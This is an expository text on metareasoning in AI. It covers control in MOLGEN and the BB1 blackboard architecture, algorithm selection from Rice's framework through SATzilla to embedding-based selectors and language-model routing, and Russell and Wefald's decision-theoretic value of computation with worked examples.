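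MOLGEN combined two earlier approaches. Gerald Sussman's program HACKER made plans early and repaired them when they failed. Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH postponed decisions so that later information could settle them, and Sacerdoti criticised HACKER for wasted work. Sussman and Ira Goldstein replied that mistakes and repairs are a normal part of solving a hard problem. Stefik compromised by having MOLGEN guess only when it could do nothing else, so the amount of guessing measured how much knowledge the program lacked. He wrote that MOLGEN was guaranteed to make no wrong moves while it stayed in the least-commitment cycle. After a guess, though, the guarantee can only mean that the new steps follow correctly from the guess, which may be wrong.

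A bug in an early version of MOLGEN gave some evidence about which parts of this control mattered. MOLGEN's priorities favoured comparing goals first, then extending the plan, then filling in details. The bug reversed this order. The program still seemed to make the same correct decisions, but only after starting a great many tasks and suspending them for lack of information. This suggests that suspending steps protected MOLGEN from bad choices, while the priorities mostly saved work. However, the faulty version never completed a plan, and Stefik made no systematic measurements.

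### BB1: a second blackboard for control

MOLGEN's strategy operators could choose among design steps, but the rule for moving between the operators was fixed. Barbara Hayes-Roth's BB1 let a program write and rewrite its control plan while it worked. BB1 is a *blackboard system*, in which independent pieces of expertise, called knowledge sources, read from a shared store of partial results and add to it. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* describes many systems organised like HEARSAY-II, a speech-understanding program developed between 1971 and 1976. Each knowledge source has a pattern that triggers it, and several are often ready at once, so the system has to decide which should run.

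The idea of planning on a blackboard came partly from research on people. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, modelled a person planning a day of errands as a set of mental specialists that post decisions on a blackboard. Some decisions are about the errands and others about how to approach the planning. People in these studies didn't always work from the general to the specific. A detail could change the whole plan, as when someone remembered that groceries perish or that the mechanic would finish with the car late in the day.

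Stefik, who had exchanged ideas with them, agreed with much of this but criticised how the model was organised. They described its specialists as uncoordinated, yet some specialists, with names such as "referee", set priorities for the rest. The model also kept facts about errands and facts about control in the same part of the blackboard.

Hayes-Roth's *A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (1985, reprinted in 2014) describes BB1, which has a domain blackboard for the problem and a separate control blackboard for decisions about how to solve it, each with its own knowledge sources. Van Harmelen lists six levels on the control blackboard. The *problem* is what the system has decided to solve, and the *strategy* is a general sequence for solving it. A *focus* is a temporary preference for certain actions, and a *policy* is a permanent one. The *to-do set* holds the actions that are waiting,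 and the *chosen action* is the one scheduled to run. Each focus has a weight, a reason, a test for when it should expire, and a record of what led the system to adopt it.

In each cycle, BB1 carries out the chosen action, which may change either blackboard. It then adds any newly triggered actions to the to-do set, rates every waiting action against the current control plan, and schedules the one with the highest rating. It schedules control actions the same way as domain actions, so it can revise its control plan between any two steps of its work.

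### Planning a day of errands

This invented example shows how BB1's cycle could plan a day of errands. It is nearly 11:00, and a person has to eat lunch at 12:00, which takes an hour, and collect a car at 5:00. They also have to fetch a prescription, buy a present and return a library book, which take half an hour each. The planner puts each of these three errands in the first half-hour still free. A permanent policy gives control actions priority over domain actions. The table shows the ratings of the errands that are still waiting.

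| Cycle | Action | Current focus afterwards | Ratings of waiting errands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Post a strategy: place errands with set times first, then the others | None | None yet |
| 2 | Post the first focus | Errands with set times | Lunch 90, car 80, others 0 |
| 3 | Put lunch at 12:00 | Errands with set times | Car 80, others 0 |
| 4 | Put the car at 5:00 | Errands with set times | Others 0 |
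| 5 | Replace the focus, which has met its goal | Most important errand first | Prescription 90, present 60, book 20 |
| 6 | Put the prescription at 11:00, and note that the library is next door to the pharmacy | Most important errand first | Present 60, book 20 |
| 7 | Replace the focus before it has met its goal | Errands near a planned stop | Book 80, present 30 |
| 8 | Put the book at 11:30 | Errands near a planned stop | Present 30 |
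| 9 | Put the present at 1:00 | None needed | None |

The planner follows its strategy until cycle 6, when the note about the library triggers a control knowledge source. This source looks for an unplaced errand next door to a placed one, and it may act only if there is enough time for all the remaining errands. The two that remain need one hour, and four and a half hours are free. The planner had been placing important errands first so that they would not be left out. Since there is now time for everything, it switches its focus to shorter walks. If it had kept the old focus, it would have scheduled the present for 11:30, and the person would have had to return to the library after lunch.

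The episode simplifies BB1's bookkeeping. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) describes, step by step, a real run of PROTEAN, a system that used BB1 to model the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Eight of the first nine cycles went into setting up and updating the control plan. PROTEAN positioned parts of a protein, such as helices, by *anchoring* each one to a reference helix and *yoking* pairs of them to each other.

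On cycle 27, PROTEAN's highest-rated action was to yoke helices 2 and 3 (rated 196), but it could not do this because helix 3 was not yet anchored. It instead anchored helix 2, the best available action (rated 92). This left helix 2 with an unmanageably large number of possible positions, which triggered a control source that added a focus on reducing them. The high rating of the blocked yoking action triggered another control source, which added the goal of anchoring helix 3.

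PROTEAN anchored helix 3 on cycle 30 and removed that goal on cycle 31. It reduced the positions of helix 2 on cycle 32, removed that focus on cycle 33, and yoked helices 2 and 3 on cycle 34. The original plan had stayed on the control blackboard, so PROTEAN could return to it without rebuilding it. In the errand episode, by contrast, the planner dropped a focus because the reason for it no longer held.

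The source that added the goal of anchoring helix 3 responds to a promising action that cannot run. Johnson and Hayes-Roth also designed a source that starts from an important focus and looks for ways to create actions that serve it, but they had not yet implemented it. The two can lead to different work when several foci are active, because an action that fits many minor foci may get the highest total rating while no action serves the most important focus.

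### Opportunistic control and fixed programs

Control of this kind is called *opportunistic*, because the system can depart from its plan when a result makes another step better. The alternative is a fixed control program. In S.1, a tool for building expert systems, programmers wrote such programs as *control blocks*, using sequences, conditions and loops as in ordinary programming. A fixed program can also respond to surprises, but only where its author included a test for them.

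Flexible control is most useful when a system's usual methods stop working. *Soft Control of Cognitive Processes* (Fehling, 1982) points out that expert systems rely on large rules of thumb, which keep chains of reasoning short and make control fairly easy. When a case falls outside those rules, the system has to reason from more general principles in many smaller steps. A control method designed for the rules of thumb will probably be useless for this, so the system needs a new control plan as well as a new solver. Fehling was developing a program to choose and change control plans for other expert systems, but the paper reports no results from it.

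The disadvantage of opportunistic control is that a developer cannot easily predict what the system will do. With a control block, the developer can read the next step from the program. To predict on cycle 27 that PROTEAN would spend cycle 32 reducing the positions of helix 2, a developer would have needed to know how many positions the anchoring would leave, which control sources this would trigger, and how the new foci would change every rating. A new control source can also change the order of work in a part of the run that its author never considered. BB1 records why it adopted each focus and what triggered it, which makes a run easier to explain afterwards but not much easier to predict.

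PROTEAN's run shows that one system can follow a plan, respond to an unexpected result and return to the plan. It does not show how much this flexibility helped, because Johnson and Hayes-Roth did not compare PROTEAN with a fixed program for the same protein. They left discussion of the overhead of control to another paper and reported only that the evidence so far suggested that the benefits outweighed it.

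MOLGEN was easier to predict than BB1 in one important respect, because it never guessed while it had other work to do, but this rule also made it rigid. Stefik noted that if a problem has many solutions, almost any plan will work, and it is reasonable to guess early and avoid the bookkeeping that postponing decisions requires. But he designed MOLGEN assuming that few genetics experiments would succeed. For other problems, he suggested adding a strategy layer that could act on a strong hunch before the other work ran out.

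## Choosing a solver before work begins

MOLGEN and BB1 made their control decisions while they worked on a problem. A system can also decide which solver to use, or which to try first, before any solver has run. It must then rely only on expectations, such as how often each solver succeeds and how long it takes. Rosenschein and Singh published a simple model of this decision in 1983, and van Harmelen developed it to find out how much effort the decision is worth.

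Suppose a system has a thorough solver and a quick one. The thorough solver succeeds with probability *p*₁ and costs *c*₁ to run, and the quick solver succeeds with probability *p*₂ and costs *c*₂. If the one it runs first fails, the system runs the other. It always pays for the first run but pays for the second only after a failure, so the average costs are:

> thorough solver first: *c*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*c*₂
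>
> quick solver first: *c*₂ + (1 − *p*₂)*c*₁

The first expression minus the second is *p*₂*c*₁ − *p*₁*c*₂. The thorough solver should therefore go first when *p*₁/*c*₁ is greater than *p*₂/*c*₂, that is, when its chance of success per unit of cost is higher. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 10, while the quick solver succeeds 50% of the time at a cost of 2. The average cost is 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 10.8 if the thorough solver goes first and 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 if the quick one does. The chance that at least one succeeds is 80% in either order. The quick solver should go first because its ratio is 0.25, compared with 0.06 for the thorough one.

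The same rule works for any number of solvers, with the system running them in decreasing order of this ratio. However, the model treats the solvers as independent, so that one solver's failure does not affect the others' chances of success. This assumption is often wrong, because a problem that is hard for one solver tends to be hard for others.

### How much effort the choice deserves

A system usually doesn't know these probabilities and costs, so its meta-level has to spend something on estimating them. Let *c*ₘ be what it spends and *p*ₘ the chance that it then picks the cheaper order. A system that picked the order by tossing a coin would pay 8.9 on average in the example, halfway between 7 and 10.8. Compared with the coin, a right choice saves 1.9, which is half the gap between the two orders, and a wrong choice loses 1.9. The expected saving is therefore half the gap multiplied by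 *p*ₘ − (1 − *p*ₘ), minus the cost of choosing:

> saving = (2*p*ₘ − 1) × |*p*₁*c*₂ − *p*₂*c*₁| / 2 − *c*ₘ

A meta-level that is right 90% of the time gains 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 before subtracting its own overhead, so it is worth having only if that overhead is less than 1.52.

More effort should make the choice more accurate, but van Harmelen assumed diminishing returns. One of his illustrations uses the curve *p*ₘ = 1 − ½e^(−*c*ₘ), which starts at 50% with no effort and approaches 100%. With this curve, the saving in the example is largest when the meta-level spends about 0.64, which lets it choose correctly 74% of the time and saves 0.26 overall. If it spends 1.46, it chooses correctly 88% of the time, but the extra effort cancels the saving. Other curves would put the best amount elsewhere, but more deliberation must eventually produce a net loss, because even a perfect choice is worth only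 1.9 and the effort spent deliberating has no upper limit.

Van Harmelen expected harder choices to deserve more deliberation and to yield smaller savings. With this curve, that is true only when the gap between the orders is large enough. If the meta-level in the example needed 50% more effort to reach any given accuracy, the best amount of effort would fall from 0.64 to 0.35. If it needed twice the effort, it would be best not to deliberate at all. Van Harmelen also used the model to explain why toy problems rarely show the value of a meta-level. The right choice on such problems is so easy to find that almost any real deliberation is too much.

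A coin toss is a weak baseline, since a designer would normally fix a sensible order in advance. If the designer's order is right with probability *p*₀, a meta-level saves (*p*ₘ − *p*₀) times the full gap, minus *c*ₘ. (Van Harmelen's formula for this case has an additional factor of 2(1 − *p*₀), which seems to be an error because it counts the chance of a wrong default twice.) If the default is right 80% of the time and the meta-level 90%, the meta-level saves only 0.38 before *c*ₘ is subtracted, a quarter of what it saved over the coin toss.

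### Rice's formulation

The two-solver model gives each solver a single success rate, as if all problems were alike. But a solver that is poor on average may be the best one for a particular problem. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, set out a general framework for making the choice separately for each problem instance. It has five parts:

- The *problem space* contains every instance that might come up. For the delivery robot, an instance is one trip.
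- The *feature space* contains measurements of an instance that a system can take before solving it, such as the straight-line distance of the trip.
- The *algorithm space* contains the available solvers, here the rough planner and the exact planner.
- The *performance measure* scores each algorithm on each instance, for example by total delivery time.
- The *selection mapping* is a rule that takes an instance's features and returns an algorithm, such as "use the exact planner for trips over eight kilometres".

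The task is to find the selection mapping that gives the best performance over the instances the system will receive. If *f*(*x*) is the features of instance *x* and *S* is the mapping, the system runs the algorithm *S*(*f*(*x*)) on *x*. The mapping receives only the features, so if straight-line distance is the only feature, it must choose the same algorithm for two trips of equal distance, even if one involves a long detour to a bridge. Good features are essential, and Rice called finding them one of the "most important, yet nebulous" parts of the problem.

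Researchers have studied algorithm selection most in propositional satisfiability, or SAT. Each SAT instance is a logical formula, and the solver has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. In one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of the 300 instances. Choosing the best solver for each instance would have solved 92%.

The solver with the best average performance is the *single best solver*. It plays the same role as the designer's default in the two-solver model, and a selector is useful only if it does better. The *virtual best solver* is an imaginary selector that always picks the best solver for the instance and spends nothing on choosing. Researchers score real selectors by how much of the gap between these two they close:

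> gap closed = (single best − selector) / (single best − virtual best)

A selector that solved 89% of the 2014 instances would have closed 80% of the gap. A score of 0% means the selector did no better than the default, and a negative score means it did worse.

A selector's measured performance depends on what researchers average. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) tests a selector for solvers that look for the shortest tour through a set of points. The selector closed 66% of the total gap when measured by cost. When measured by rank, with 60 seconds per problem, it closed 48% of the total gap but an average of 76% per instance. The per-instance average is higher because it leaves out ties and covers only a small part of the test set.

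### SATzilla, step by step

SATzilla was the first selector to outperform individual SAT solvers. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes the version entered in the 2007 SAT Competition. To build it, Xu and colleagues collected 4,811 formulas from earlier contests and ran seven solvers on each, with a limit of 1,200 seconds. They kept only the formulas that at least one solver could solve, about 68% of the total.

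SATzilla starts on a new formula by *presolving*, which means running one or two solvers briefly in case the formula is easy. For formulas from the competition's random category, it ran a solver called March_dl04 for five seconds, which solved 47.8% of them, and then SAPS for two seconds, which solved 28.8% of the remainder. Xu and colleagues chose SAPS partly because its running times had almost no correlation with those of March_dl04, so it had a good chance of solving formulas that March_dl04 had not. The ratio rule shows why such short runs should come first. With the full 1,200 seconds, March_dl04 solved 85% of the random formulas and took 269 seconds on average. Its five-second run had about 30 times as much chance of success per second as the full run.

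If presolving fails, SATzilla measures 48 features of the formula. Some are simple, such as the number of variables and the ratio of clauses (the separate conditions that make up the formula) to variables. Others come from *probing*, in which SATzilla runs a search for a second and records its progress. Measuring the features took about three seconds for random formulas, but some industrial formulas would have needed up to 1,200 seconds. If measurement isn't finished after 60 seconds, SATzilla stops it and runs a fixed *backup solver*. This happened with 19% of the industrial formulas. The backup was the solver that had done best on training instances where presolving and feature measurement had both failed.

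When SATzilla has the features, it predicts how long each solver would take. Each solver has its own statistical model, a weighted sum of selected features and products of features:

> log(running time) ≈ *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*ₙφₙ

The φs are the values measured on the formula, and training fits the weights *w* to past running times, with a small penalty for large weights. The models predict the logarithm of the running time because running times range from milliseconds to weeks.

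Some of the runs used for training stopped at the time limit of 1,200 seconds. A solver that hadn't finished by then might have needed 1,201 seconds or a month, so recording its time as 1,200 would make it look too fast. Xu and colleagues first fitted each model with unfinished runs recorded as 1,200 seconds. They then used the model to estimate how long those runs would have taken, given that they took more than 1,200 seconds, and refitted it with the estimates. They repeated these two steps until the results settled.

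Running times are easier to predict if one already knows whether the formula is satisfiable, but that is what the solver has to find out. SATzilla therefore uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the formula is satisfiable. It uses this estimate to combine predictions from two models that Xu and colleagues trained, one on satisfiable formulas and the other on unsatisfiable ones. The classifier was right for 94% of random formulas but only 70% of handmade ones.

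SATzilla runs the solver with the shortest predicted time, and if that solver crashes, it runs the next best. Because the predictions are imperfect, adding a solver can make the whole system worse: SATzilla may pick the new solver when another would do better. Xu and colleagues tried every subset of the seven solvers and kept only three for random formulas.

Two versions of SATzilla, one trained on random formulas and the other on handmade ones, won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze in the 2007 competition, which had more than 30 entrants. In the developers' tests on a mixture of random, handmade and industrial formulas, SATzilla took 159 seconds on average and the best single solver took 389. SATzilla was more than three times as fast as the best single solver on random formulas, but only about 23% faster on industrial ones. The features of industrial formulas took a long time to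 compute, and one solver, Eureka, already solved 84% of those formulas, so choosing among solvers could save less time. These averages include the time for presolving and measuring features but leave out every formula that none of the seven solvers could solve.

*Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) explains that SATzilla2012 first uses the numbers of clauses and variables to predict whether the other features can be measured quickly enough. If not, it runs a backup solver without measuring them. SATzilla2012 also replaced the prediction of running times with a vote on pairs of solvers. Its training penalised each wrong vote by the time it would lose, so preferring a solver that was only a second slower counted as a small error.

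### Selectors in 2026

SATzilla's features took expert knowledge to design and apply only to SAT. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (Szeider, 2026) presents ZeroFolio, a selector that doesn't need such features. It reads the file that describes the problem as plain text, shuffles its lines and keeps the first 10,000 characters. A general-purpose *embedding model* converts this sample into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. ZeroFolio then finds the ten training instances with the most similar lists and picks the solver that did best on them, giving the closest instances the most weight.

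Szeider tested ZeroFolio on 11 benchmarks from seven fields, using the same settings throughout. For four of them, the table compares ZeroFolio with a standard machine-learning method, a random forest that used features designed by experts. Scores are average running times in seconds, where an unsolved instance counts as ten times the time limit.

| Benchmark | Single best solver | Random forest | ZeroFolio | Virtual best solver | Gap closed by forest | Gap closed by ZeroFolio |
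|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT formulas (SAT12-ALL) | 3,066 | 956 | 1,158 | 271 | 75% | 68% |
| Logic programs (ASP-POTASSCO) | 1,015 | 784 | 570 | 440 | 40% | 77% |
| Graph problems (GRAPHS-2015) | 29,155 | 31,028 | 26,385 | 20,769 | −22% | 33% |
| Mixed-integer programs (MIP-2016) | 3,008 | 2,860 | 2,516 | 282 | 5% | 18% |

ZeroFolio beat the forest on nine of the 11 benchmarks, but much of its advantage came from how it chooses solvers, not from using text instead of expert features. When Szeider applied the same nearest-neighbour method to the expert features, the result beat ZeroFolio on eight of the 11. ZeroFolio is also practical because it needs no one to design features and costs about 0.2 cents per instance. Combining the two kinds of information can also help. On the SAT benchmark, a combination of ZeroFolio and the forest scored 857, better than either alone.

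Szeider also compared ZeroFolio with AutoFolio, an older system that tunes its whole selection method to each benchmark. ZeroFolio scored 6–9% worse on the three benchmarks with published AutoFolio results, which come from a 2015 algorithm-selection competition. The comparison is rough because the competition used different data splits and, for two benchmarks, more instances.

Whether a system selects a solver at all may matter more than which learning method it uses to select one. *LLM-Guided Graph Generation for Structure-Based Local Improvement Methods* (2026) compares five selectors, which choose among configurations of an optimisation program. The best single configuration had a win rate of about 18–22%, depending on the random seed. All five selectors exceeded 31%, but none reached 50% or was best on every seed.

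### Running several solvers as a hedge

A system that cannot predict well which solver will do best can run several in parallel. On a single processor, it can switch rapidly between them and stop when one finishes. Huberman, Lukose and Hogg introduced the term *algorithm portfolio* for this approach in 1997, and the algorithms in a portfolio may get different shares of the processor's time. Researchers now use the term for almost any method that draws on several solvers, including solver selection.

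Suppose one solver takes 10 seconds and another takes 1,000 on half the instances, and the times are reversed on the other half. Either solver alone averages 505 seconds. If they share the processor equally, the faster one always finishes after 20 seconds. A selector that is right 90% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 seconds, and it would have to be right about 99% of the time to beat sharing. But if the slower solver took only 30 seconds, any selector that was right more than half the time would beat sharing. A system should therefore share the processor between solvers when its predictions are unreliable and a wrong choice would waste a lot of time, as is common in SAT.

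A system that divides its time equally among *n* solvers can take up to *n* times as long as the fastest of them would alone. If SATzilla had shared its time equally among all seven solvers, a formula that one of them could solve in 300 seconds might have taken 2,100, well past the 1,200-second limit. Running the solvers on separate processors would remove the delay, but the system would still do all the extra work.

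Many systems therefore combine hedging with selection. SATzilla runs presolvers as a small hedge before making its main choice. A later SAT system, 3S, combines selection with a schedule of several solvers. Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007) learned how to interleave solvers from past running times alone, without instance features. A system can also switch solvers or restart one partway through, based on how the run is going.

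### Choosing among language models

A service with access to several language models faces the same selection problem for every query. The models are the solvers, the query's text provides the features, and performance combines the quality of the answer with its price and delay. The selector, usually called a *router* in this setting, could work much like ZeroFolio by embedding the query, finding similar past queries and choosing the model with the best record on them. Kherrour (2026) notes in *Adaptive Meta-Reasoning for Algorithm Selection in Cognitive Agent Architectures* that agents built on language models must also choose among retrieval methods, reasoning modes and planning routines.

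The service could instead try a cheap model first and call an expensive one only if the first answer is wrong. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 per query and is right 70% of the time, and the expensive one costs 20 and is always right. If the service could recognise every wrong answer, it would pay an average of 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 per query and return no wrong answers.

But this is harder with language models than with SAT solvers. When a SAT solver runs out of time, the system can detect the failure, whereas a wrong answer from a language model may look just like a right one. If the service's check catches only 80% of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one, the average cost falls to 5.8, but 6% of all answers are wrong. The best design therefore depends on both the quality of the check and the success rate of the cheap model. A router that chooses one model in advance does not need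 such a check while it runs, but its developers still need reliable judgements of past answers to train it.

### Instances unlike the training set

All these selectors learn from past instances, so their test scores can be misleading if the test instances are too similar to the training instances. The best evidence of this comes from *black-box optimisation*, in which a solver searches for the lowest value of a function but can only try inputs and see the results. A common benchmark has 24 families of functions, each with many shifted or otherwise altered versions. Researchers often train a selector on some versions from each family and test it on others.

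Petelin and Cenikj (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, showed that useless features can score well on this test. They made one set of features by scaling the function's values at random, applying an arbitrary operation such as a sine, and summarising the results with a number such as their average. They then trained models to rank five solvers and measured the share of pairs each model put in the wrong order. A model that gave the same average ranking every time got about 30% of the pairs wrong. The model with the meaningless features got 13% wrong, close to the 10% for a standard set of expert features. A model that received only the name of the family got 5% wrong, the best result.

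The models had apparently learned to identify the problem family and the solvers that had worked on it. When Petelin and Cenikj tested them on families absent from the training data, all of them, including those using the standard features, did about as well as the fixed average ranking.

Selectors can also rely on properties that have no effect on the solvers. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) used two solvers that only compare a function's values to see which is lower. Stretching or squeezing the scale of those values without changing their order doesn't affect how the solvers behave or which one is best, but it changes many of the features the selector uses.

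Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict how likely one solver was to beat the other. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.85 on the original test functions but only 0.23 after the change of scale. A model that used only features unaffected by the change scored 0.45 both times, and one that used features calculated from the order of the values scored 0.66 both times. Developers can therefore partly fix this problem, at least when they know which information the solvers use.

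However, no such fix worked for entirely new functions. When Tanaka and colleagues held out whole families of functions, the median R² was −0.16 or lower for every method they tried. A selector can still choose well when it predicts performance badly, because it only needs to rank the right solver first. In a separate test with six solvers, the change of scale reduced a selector's win rate against the single best solver from 70% to 60%, counting each tie as half a win.

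Practical problems may differ from a benchmark even more than the benchmark's families differ from each other. Designers often choose benchmark functions for what they reveal about a solver's behavior, and *Benchmarking that Matters* (2025) argues that industrial problems are unlikely to follow the same distribution. In *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) tested this with two academic benchmarks and two sets of practical problems, one on planning robot movements and the other on planning drone routes. They trained selectors to choose among eight solvers using one of these four sets, then tested them on all four.

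On the smallest problems, most selectors did no better on a new set than a baseline that used only average performance. The solver that did best on the robot problems was typically among the weakest overall, so a default solver chosen on another set could be a very poor choice. When one solver was clearly best in the training data, selectors typically learned to pick it nearly every time.

In one exception, a selector that Cenikj and colleagues trained on an academic benchmark beat the baseline on drone problems by as much as 0.8, on a scale where 0 means always picking the worst solver and 1 means always picking the best. Much of that advantage disappeared when they rescaled the measurements, a step that earlier studies had recommended for making selectors more general. They did not establish why this transfer succeeded when others failed, so a developer could not have relied on it. Selectors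 trained on a mixture of all four sets all beat the baseline, but they were no longer being tested on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

A system could treat a new instance as unfamiliar if it is far from everything in the training data, and then share time among several solvers. This would catch only some of the failures, because earlier work that Cenikj and colleagues describe found that the same solvers sometimes performed differently on instances with similar features. A choice that was right at the start can also become wrong later. Kherrour trained classifiers that were up to 84% accurate at picking the pathfinding algorithm that would use the least memory, but they could not revise that choice if the surroundings changed after the algorithm had started.

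## The value of one more step of computation

A meta-level can make a new choice before every step of a search, rather than choosing a solver once before work begins. Russell and Wefald developed a theory of this finer control, which treats a search step as a decision, just like an action in the world. A search step has no direct effect on the world, so its value has to come from changing what the agent does next. If the agent would have acted the same way without it, the step wasted time.

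*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014; first published in 2012) traces the idea to J. E. Matheson, who in 1968 applied an existing theory of the value of information to computations. In the same year, I. J. Good independently suggested controlling search in chess this way.

### What a computation is worth

Suppose an agent would currently choose action α. It could first carry out a computation *S* and then choose αₛ, which may or may not be the same action. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, gives the value of the computation as:

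> *V*(*S*) = *U*([*S*]) − *U*([α])

Here [α] is the state of the world if the agent acts at once, [*S*] is the state if it computes first and then acts, and *U* measures how good a state is. If a delay costs the same whichever action the agent finally takes, the value splits into a benefit and a cost:

> *V*(*S*) = Δ(*S*) − *TC*(|*S*|), where Δ(*S*) = *U*(αₛ) − *U*(α)

|*S*| is the time the computation takes, and *TC* is the cost of that much time. For the delivery robot, four minutes of planning at the kerb delay the parcel by four minutes on any route, so the split is reasonable.

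The agent can't know the result of a computation before running it, so it has to average the benefit over the possible results. Suppose action A is worth 10 and action B has an expected worth of 8. An analysis of B would show whether it is worth 14, which has probability 0.25, or 6, which has probability 0.75. If the result is 14, the agent switches to B and gains 4. If the result is 6, the agent still takes A and gains nothing. The expected benefit is therefore 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the analysis is worth running if the time and other resources it uses are worth less than that.

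Analysing the action that already looks best can also be worthwhile. Suppose A's estimated value of 10 is the average of two equally likely values, 13 and 7. If the analysis shows 7, the agent switches to B, which is worth 8, and gains 1, so the expected benefit is 0.5. A result of 13 adds nothing to the benefit, because the agent would have taken A anyway.

### Looking only one step ahead

Ideally, the agent would keep running whichever computational step has the highest value until none has a positive value, and then act. But the value of a step depends on what the agent might compute afterwards, and the number of possible sequences of steps grows very quickly. Russell and Wefald therefore made two simplifying assumptions. Under the *meta-greedy* assumption, the agent compares individual steps instead of whole sequences. Under the *single-step* assumption, it values each step as if it were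 the last one before acting.

Together, these assumptions can make an agent stop too early. Suppose A is worth 10 again, and B is worth 8 plus two independent unknown amounts, each equally likely to be +1.5 or −1.5. Examining one amount would change B's expected worth to 9.5 or 6.5. Both are below 10, so neither examination alone would change the choice, and the agent takes A at once. But if it examined both amounts, it would have a 0.25 chance of finding that B is worth 11. Switching to B would then gain 1, so examining both would gain 0.25 on average.

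Dropping either assumption would correct the mistake. Without the meta-greedy assumption, the agent could treat the two examinations as one long computation. If each examination costs *c*, this computation is worth 0.25 − 2*c*, which is positive when *c* is below 0.125. Without the single-step assumption, the agent could value the first examination together with the best way to continue. Because it can stop after a bad first result, it runs only 1.5 examinations on average. Starting is then worth 0.25 − 1.5*c*, which is positive when *c* is below about 0.17.

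Hay and colleagues call the policy that makes both assumptions *myopic*. They proved that whenever this policy finds a computation worth running, the optimal policy would also keep computing, though perhaps with a different computation. The myopic policy may, however, stop when the optimal one would continue. They also proved that stopping is optimal if the myopic policy would stop now and in every state that further computation could lead to. The example with two unknowns does not meet this condition, because after a good first result the second examination is worth 0.5 before subtracting its cost.

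### Choosing search steps in Othello

Russell and Wefald used these assumptions in MGSS*, the Othello program that beat alpha-beta search. The program builds a tree of possible moves and replies. At each step, it extends the tree at one leaf by adding all the moves available there. The new positions change the program's estimate for that leaf, and the change may carry up the tree to one of the moves the program could make now. If the current best move is worth *m*, the expected benefit of a step that affects some other move is:

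> E[Δ(*S*)] = ∫ *p*(*x*)(*x* − *m*) d*x*, for *x* from *m* to ∞

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the other move's value after the step. The program estimates this density from statistics on Othello positions. The calculation is the same as for actions A and B, but with a continuous range of possible results.

Evaluating the formula at every leaf would be slow, so the program first rules out leaves that cannot affect its choice. Suppose the best move is worth 5, and the opponent has a reply that limits another move to 3. Exploring the opponent's other replies cannot raise that move above 3, because the opponent can still choose the first reply. The program can ignore those other replies unless its estimate of the first one changes. Alpha-beta search skips positions for similar reasons.

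*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013; first published in 1990) gives figures for an improved version, MGSS2, which played against an alpha-beta program with the same evaluation function. MGSS2 adds one new position at a time instead of all the moves at a leaf, so it can drop a move as soon as it finds a strong enough reply.

| Alpha-beta's search depth | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
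|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, alpha-beta examined about 60 times as many positions as MGSS2. Russell called the results preliminary, and eight games are too few to show which program was stronger. He had also adjusted MGSS2's time penalty so that the program would play at least as well as alpha-beta. The difference in running time may have been smaller than the difference in positions. Russell gave no running times, and he described his formula for the value of a step as "not that easy to evaluate on the fly".

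Both programs relied on the single-step assumption, which Russell and Wefald had shown to be "untenable in general". It may have done little harm in Othello because extending one leaf can change which move looks best.

### Deliberation as a decision process

To find out what a step is really worth, the agent has to take account of everything it might compute later. Hay and colleagues did this by modelling deliberation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices with uncertain results. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines such a *metalevel decision process* by four parts:

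- The *states* are the agent's possible beliefs about its problem.
- The *actions* are the computations it can run, plus an action ⊥ that ends deliberation.
- The *transition function* gives the probability that a computation will change one belief into another.
- The *reward* for a computation is negative and equal to its cost. The reward for ⊥ is the expected utility of the best action, given the agent's belief at that point.

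If each computation lowers the agent's net utility by *c* and the agent runs *N* of them, the best policy maximises the average of the final action's expected utility minus *cN*.

In Hay and colleagues' main example, each computation simulates one action and ends in success or failure. At first, the agent considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* simulations, it estimates the rate as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An untried action starts at 1/2, and one success raises the estimate to 2/3. If the agent also has a safe action that succeeds 70% of the time, a single simulation cannot change its choice. Two successes in a row have a probability of 1/3 and would raise the estimate to 3/4, so the agent would switch.

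On average, an optimal policy runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by *c*, the penalty for each computation. The value of perfect information is what the agent would gain by learning everything relevant for free. When the choice is between one untried action and one safe action, the policy also never runs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, which is 247 when *c* is 0.001.

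Other problems have no strict limit on how long an agent should deliberate. Suppose the safe action succeeds half the time, while the other action's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. If one simulation of the other action succeeds and the next fails, or the reverse, the agent returns to its original belief. If simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile again. Two simulations cancel out in this way with probability 4/9, so deliberation can last any length of time, though longer runs are less likely. (Hay and colleagues give this probability as 1/3, which seems to be a slip.) An agent can therefore be right to keep computing even after its past computation has lost it more utility than the decision is worth, because it cannot recover that loss.

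### Why simulations are not slot machines

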